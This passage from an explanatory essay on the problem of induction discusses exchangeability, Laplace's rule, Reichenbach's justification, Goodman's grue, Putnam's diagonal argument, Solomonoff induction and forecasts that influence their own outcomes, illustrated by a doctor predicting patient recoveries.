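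The same is true of the doctor who nearly followed the straight rule, using a beta prior with both constants equal to 0.001. If seven of the first ten patients recover, this doctor's regret is 7.0, compared with 1.1 for Laplace's rule, even though the doctor's prediction for the eleventh patient is almost exactly 0.7. Making the constants smaller increases this regret without limit, and at zero the loss under this score is infinite because the rule fails strict coherence. But if all ten patients recover, the doctor's loss is only 0.7, while the loss for Laplace's rule is 2.4. The scores measure the loss for each kind of record, but to decide whether the risk is worth taking, the doctor still needs an opinion about how likely the treatment is to work for everyone or for no one.

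## Does judging events exchangeable justify expecting the future to resemble the past?

The doctor has an opinion about how likely the treatment is to work on patients nobody has treated yet. So far we have asked whether such opinions are coherent and how well they score. David Hume asked whether past cases give us any reason to expect one thing rather than another in future cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma. All the bread we have eaten has nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. We can't prove this as we would prove a theorem, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption is circular. Hume concluded that we form these expectations by habit, although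 he thought the habit served us well.

Probability seems to offer a way around the first half of the dilemma. Perhaps we can prove mathematically that the next loaf will probably nourish us, even though we can't prove that it will.

### Requirement or judgement

Carnap's early work on inductive logic treated exchangeability as a requirement of reason. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that on this view, anyone with no evidence about the order of events should treat the order as irrelevant. De Finetti instead thought exchangeability was a personal judgement about a particular situation, and that making it requires knowledge of that situation.

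An example from the encyclopedia supports de Finetti. Suppose a woman has been under 40 on all 39 of her birthdays. Laplace's rule would give a probability of 40/41 that she will be under 40 on her next birthday. We reject this number because we know she will be 40, and a doctor who judges patients exchangeable likewise relies on some knowledge of patients.

Zabell believes that de Finetti solved Hume's problem. Someone who judges past and future events exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. People with different priors will still give different probabilities. Zabell thinks critics can object only to the idea that beliefs are probabilities that change in a certain way, or to the vagueness of Hume's question about how the future is supposed to resemble the past.

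Expecting the future to resemble the past requires slightly more than exchangeability, since someone who is certain that a coin is fair will never move towards the observed frequency. A bigger gap is that critics can ask why anyone should judge events exchangeable at all. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, points out that the rules of probability don't require it. Someone may start out confident that they will see 100 black ravens and then a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, they can expect a white one without breaking any of those rules.

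Even slight confidence in that hypothesis can produce this effect. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 1% and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. A run of 100 black ravens has a probability of 1/101 under Laplace's rule, while the hypothesis makes it certain. After the run, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.505, and the next raven is black with probability 0.49.

Schwarz asks whether every counter-inductive opinion must violate exchangeability. It need not if the sequence is finite, as the urn of five black and five white balls shows. But in an infinite exchangeable sequence, a success can never make the next success less likely, so Zabell's argument does rule out counter-induction of that sort.

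We also have a practical reason to have some symmetry in our opinions. A thousand ravens, each black or white, can appear in about 10^301 sequences, and nobody can store a probability for each. (Schwarz gives about a nonillion, which is the figure for 100 ravens.) Someone who regards the ravens as exchangeable needs only 1,001 probabilities, one for each number of black ravens. As Schwarz says, this may help explain why people reason inductively, but it doesn't show that the beliefs they store this way are correct.

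Evidence can't supply the missing justification either. The doctor can check whether recovery rates rose or fell over the first 100 patients, and a clear trend would be a good reason to give up exchangeability. But finding no trend supports exchangeability for the next 100 only if we assume they resemble the first 100, and Hume said we could not support that assumption without circularity.

### Justification relative to assumptions

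Huttegger defends a more modest claim on de Finetti's behalf, that someone who uses Laplace's rule but denies that the events are exchangeable is inconsistent. On his view, being rational means learning in ways that fit our inductive assumptions, and those assumptions have no further foundation that every rational person must accept.

The philosopher Colin Howson compared this with deductive logic, which we can use to work out what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept. In his analogy, the prior is the premise, updating on the evidence is the rule of inference, and the new probabilities are the conclusion. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that the prior and the rule cannot be separated in this way.

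De Canson's argument depends on how we read the instruction to update. It may mean only that a person should not hold this prior and this evidence while drawing a different conclusion from the one updating gives. A person can then comply by changing the prior, so the instruction doesn't determine what they should believe after seeing the evidence. Or it may mean that anyone who has this prior and this evidence ought to adopt the conclusion. Howson needs this second reading, but it requires people to stay as close as they can to their earlier opinions, and de Canson asks why they should if nothing supports those opinions.

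The objection seems right. On the second reading, the person who was confident of 100 black ravens and then a white one ought to expect a white raven, which is hard to accept if the original opinion had no merit. The objection doesn't refute Huttegger's claim about inconsistency, because that claim is compatible with the first reading. It implies that Laplace's rule is inconsistent with the doctor's denial of exchangeability, but it doesn't determine which of them the doctor should give up.

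### Reichenbach's bet

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification. He compared us to a patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will help but knows that nothing else could. The patient has a reason to choose the operation even without evidence that it will succeed.

For Reichenbach, induction aims to find the limit of a relative frequency. If the frequency of recoveries approaches a limit as the number of patients grows, the straight rule's estimates will eventually come within any given margin of that limit and stay there. If there is no limit, no other rule would succeed either, so we lose nothing by using the straight rule. Reichenbach called its estimates "posits", which we treat as true in the way a gambler does when placing a bet.

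However, infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee, because we can add to the observed frequency any correction that shrinks to zero as the record grows and still approach the same limit. Laplace's rule and all of Carnap's rules with a finite λ are examples. Another is a rule that assigns a probability of 0.01 to recovery for each of the first million patients, whatever happens to them, and uses the observed frequency after that. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.01 after seven recoveries in ten.

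Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is the simplest and carries the smallest risk. Simplicity is a fair reason to choose between rules that give almost the same answer, but these rules can give very different answers after ten patients. Which rule carries the smallest risk depends on how we measure risk, and under the logarithmic score the straight rule risks an infinite loss.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, tried to exclude the rival rules by adding requirements, including that a rule's answers should not depend on the language we use to describe the events. De Cooman and colleagues made a similar argument, as we saw, when they showed that only the observed frequency stays consistent however we merge or split the types. But some changes of language affect the straight rule's answers too.

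### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if we observe it before some time t and it is green, or if we observe it later and it is blue. It is "bleen" if the colours are reversed. Suppose that every emerald is either green or blue, that we have observed 100 before t, all green, and that we will observe the next one after t.

Someone who judges the emeralds exchangeable with respect to being green, and uses Laplace's rule, gives the next one a probability of 101/102, or 0.990, of being green. But all 100 emeralds were also grue. Someone who judges them exchangeable with respect to being grue will, by the same rule, give the next one a probability of 0.990 of being grue. After t, a grue emerald is blue, so this person gives green a probability of 0.010. The straight rule makes the conflict worse, because the next emerald is certain to be green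 under one description and certain to be blue under the other.

Nothing we observe before t can help us choose between the two descriptions of the emeralds. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.99 to the first description and 0.01 to the second. Every green emerald before t is equally likely under both, so after 100 of them the odds are still 99 to 1. The probability that the next emerald, observed after t, is green is then 0.980, which is high only because the person favored the first description at the start. If that emerald is green, the odds are multiplied by 101.

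Nobody who learns about one emerald from another can regard the emeralds as exchangeable under both "green" and "grue." Take two emeralds observed before t and a third observed after it. The correlation between the first two is the same under either label. The correlation between the first and third changes sign between the labels, because an emerald observed after t is grue exactly when it isn't green. Exchangeability requires the two correlations to be equal under each label, so both must be zero. If the sequence is endless, a person whose correlations are zero learns nothing about some emeralds by observing others.

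This is a serious problem for Carnap's early principle. If we have no evidence about the order of green and blue emeralds, we have none about the order of grue and bleen ones either. A principle that turned this lack of evidence into exchangeability would apply to both descriptions and so prevent us from learning. Carnap's systems avoid this only because someone has first chosen the language. Zabell therefore thinks they always contain a subjective element.

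We can reply to the grue problem with what we know about emeralds. Their colour comes from their chemistry, and we have no reason to think that t makes any difference to it. This is a better reply than objecting that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the word "green" does not, because a person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

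That knowledge came from earlier observations, so it relies on other inductive inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of philosophers, including Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha, who think Hume was wrong to look for a single assumption behind all induction. In their view, each inference depends on its own assumption about the world, which we support with another inference that depends on a different assumption. The justification then forms a chain instead of a circle. Philosophers disagree about whether this is an improvement, because the chain may never end, but it describes well how a doctor would defend treating patients as exchangeable.

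### When the order contains a pattern

Judging events exchangeable can also prevent us from learning a pattern, as with the alternating events in the last section. If they start with a failure (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), someone with a symmetric beta prior gives a success a probability of exactly 1/2 after every even number of events. After 101 events, when a success comes next, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 0.495. The person never learns the pattern, because before seeing the events they considered this order as likely as any other with the same number of successes. Reichenbach's rule finds the limit of 1/2, as it is meant to, but this doesn't help predict the next event.

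A weaker symmetry than exchangeability solves this problem. An opinion is Markov exchangeable if it assigns equal probability to any two records that begin with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as success to failure. In 1980, Diaconis and Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for such opinions, showing that if the sequence keeps returning to its starting outcome, the opinion is a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the chance of the next outcome depends only on the present one.

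Someone with such an opinion can keep separate counts for events after a success and events after a failure, as Ryu's forecaster did, and apply Laplace's rule to each. After 100 alternating events ending in a success, all 49 earlier successes were followed by a failure, so the probability that the next event is a failure is 50/51, or 0.980.

These predictions never approach the overall frequency of 1/2, so they violate Reichenbach's axiom, which requires predictions to converge on the limiting frequency if there is one. Some writers have criticized rules of inductive logic for violating it. Huttegger replies that the axiom should fail when outcomes depend on one another in a lasting way, because predictions should use that dependence and the frequencies don't show it. In the alternating sequence, copying the frequency would clearly be a mistake.

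De Finetti introduced partial exchangeability for events that we can sort into groups. A doctor may regard the women in a trial as exchangeable with one another, and the men likewise, without regarding women as exchangeable with men. Suppose two of ten men and eight of ten women recover. If the doctor ignores sex, Laplace's rule gives every new patient an 11/22, or 0.5, probability of recovery. With separate uniform priors for the two groups, the probability is 0.75 for a woman and 0.25 for a man.

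The doctor can also learn about one group from the other. Suppose the doctor gives probability 1/2 to women and men having the same recovery rate, and 1/2 to their rates being unrelated. After two of ten men recover, the probability that the first woman recovers falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If eight of ten women then recover, the odds are about 16 to 1 that the rates are unrelated, and the next woman recovers with probability 0.735. The men's record affected the doctor's predictions most when there was no data on women. Huttegger notes that analogies of this kind soon lose their influence.

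Both symmetries leave open which groups or steps to count. The doctor could also divide patients by age or by the day they arrived. Five yes-or-no characteristics would create 32 groups, so with twenty patients at least 12 groups would be empty. Likewise, counting steps from one event to the next doesn't help us predict the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., because each outcome is followed by itself half the time. We must look at the last two events to predict this sequence, and a longer pattern would require us to look back further.

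### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no single rule can solve this problem permanently. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam wanted a general learning rule whose predictions we can compute. He also wanted the rule to eventually learn any pattern that a computer program could generate, so that the probability it assigns to the actual next outcome rises above one half and stays there.

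No rule can meet both conditions, because we can use any computable rule to construct a sequence it fails to predict. We compute the rule's probability that the first event is a success. If it is above one half, we make the event a failure, and otherwise a success. We choose each later outcome in the same way, using the rule's probability given the outcomes so far. A computer program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable, but the rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half.

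For Laplace's rule, this produces the alternating sequence. The rule starts with a probability of 1/2, so the first event is a success. The probability of another success is then 2/3, so the second event is a failure, which brings the probability back to 1/2, and the pattern repeats. For the rule that counts steps from successes and failures separately, this produces two successes, two failures, two successes and so on from the fourth event on, which is the kind of sequence that defeats that rule.

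Carnap replied that his published systems assumed no order among individuals. For a future system that did, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This excluded Putnam's example of a sequence with successes at exactly the prime-numbered positions. After 1,008 events in that sequence, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.167 to a success at position 1,009, which is prime. Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam insisted that scientists could discover it. Carnap's reply is reasonable. We can build a computable rule that combines forecasters who look back one event, two events and so on, and it will learn all deterministic laws of finite span, but the rule then relies on an assumption about what nature is like.

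Putnam thought that the argument doesn't apply to scientists because they propose theories. He described a method that always uses the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true pattern, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that this method, like the Bayesian one, can learn a pattern only if that pattern is among the hypotheses it considers, and that if a computer program produces the hypotheses, Putnam's construction works against the program and the method together.

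The American researcher Ray Solomonoff made the most ambitious attempt to get around Putnam's conclusion. One of his proposals was to combine all computable forecasters, giving each a positive weight. Under the logarithmic score, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any forecaster in it by at most minus the logarithm of that forecaster's weight. If a forecaster has a weight of 1/1,000, for example, the mixture's total loss is at most about 6.9 greater than that forecaster's, whatever the sequence and however long it is. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that Solomonoff's approach solves the problem of formalizing the best possible inductive inference.

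Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more sceptical. The mixture does what Reichenbach wanted, since it succeeds whenever any computable method does. But by Putnam's argument, nobody can compute its predictions. In Leonid Levin's version of Solomonoff's approach, a computer can approach the probability of each sequence from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a computer can't approach the ratio in the same way. To use the method, we would have to decide when to stop calculating. If we use a program to decide, the resulting rule is computable and Putnam's construction defeats it.

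Solomonoff's approach also depends on the choice of language, because it favours sequences that a short program can produce, and a program's length depends on the programming language. According to Sterkenburg, the probabilities that two versions assign to any given sequence can differ by any ratio. A person could therefore choose a language in which "grue" is simple and "green" is complicated. With enough data after t, this version and one in which "green" is simple would come to agree about emeralds, but Goodman asks what to expect before we have those data.

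### Frequencies that never settle

Reichenbach promised success only if the frequency has a limit, and it may not have one. Suppose one success is followed by two failures, then four successes, eight failures and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The share of successes so far is exactly one third at the end of every block of failures and close to two thirds at the end of every block of successes, so the frequency swings between these values forever.

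Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, extend frequentism to such sequences by replacing the missing limit with the set of values to which the frequency keeps returning. For the doubling blocks, this gives success a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 2/3. They show that these bounds always satisfy the standard coherence conditions for imprecise probabilities. Conversely, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, they can construct a sequence that matches any coherent set of bounds.

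They also argue that we take the existence of a limit on faith. No finite record can refute it, because the frequency could always settle later. They cite experiments in which frequencies kept drifting over very long periods. This matters for de Finetti's approach too, because anyone who regards an endless sequence as exchangeable is certain that the frequency will settle, and so gives the doubling blocks a probability of zero.

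A sequence without a limiting frequency can still be easy to predict. In the first 1,023 events of the doubling blocks, someone who always expects the next event to match the last is wrong only nine times. Reichenbach thought that no method could succeed if there were no limit, which is true only if success means finding the limit. The upper and lower probabilities of Fröhlich and colleagues don't help predict the next event, because they describe the whole sequence, not the block we are in.

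### Forecasts that change what they predict

All these arguments assume that predictions don't affect the events. In *One Probability, Two Roles*, Lu (2026) studies cases where this is false. For example, earlier results in adaptive clinical trials affect how doctors treat later patients, and recommendation systems influence the choices they predict.

Lu distinguishes coherent forecasts, which fit together, from correct ones, which also match the actual chance of each outcome given what has happened so far. If forecasts are correct, the average difference between forecasts and outcomes approaches zero, but Lu shows that the frequency of successes still need not settle. For example, suppose the chance of success alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 from one doubling block to the next. A forecaster who knows this gives the correct chance every time, yet the frequency keeps swinging between about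 0.4 and 0.6.

Correct forecasts may even be impossible. Suppose an app announces the probability of a traffic jam on a road each day. If the probability is above one half, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. Otherwise, they all take it and cause one. Any probability the app announces will then be wrong. If it uses Laplace's rule, there will be a jam every other day, because the drivers' choices produce Putnam's sequence.

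The effect is usually weaker than that. Suppose the clinic publishes its recovery rate, and a higher rate attracts sicker patients, so that when the doctor announces a probability x, the next patient's chance of recovery is 0.9 − 0.5x. After seven recoveries in ten, the doctor announces 0.7, which lowers the next patient's chance to 0.55. Lu recommends that anyone who claims forecasts are reliable say what stays fixed when the process is repeated. Here the relation between the announcement and the patients stays fixed, but the recovery rate does not. A doctor who understands this will announce 0.6, the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. A doctor who keeps announcing the observed frequency will approach 0.6 only after many patients.
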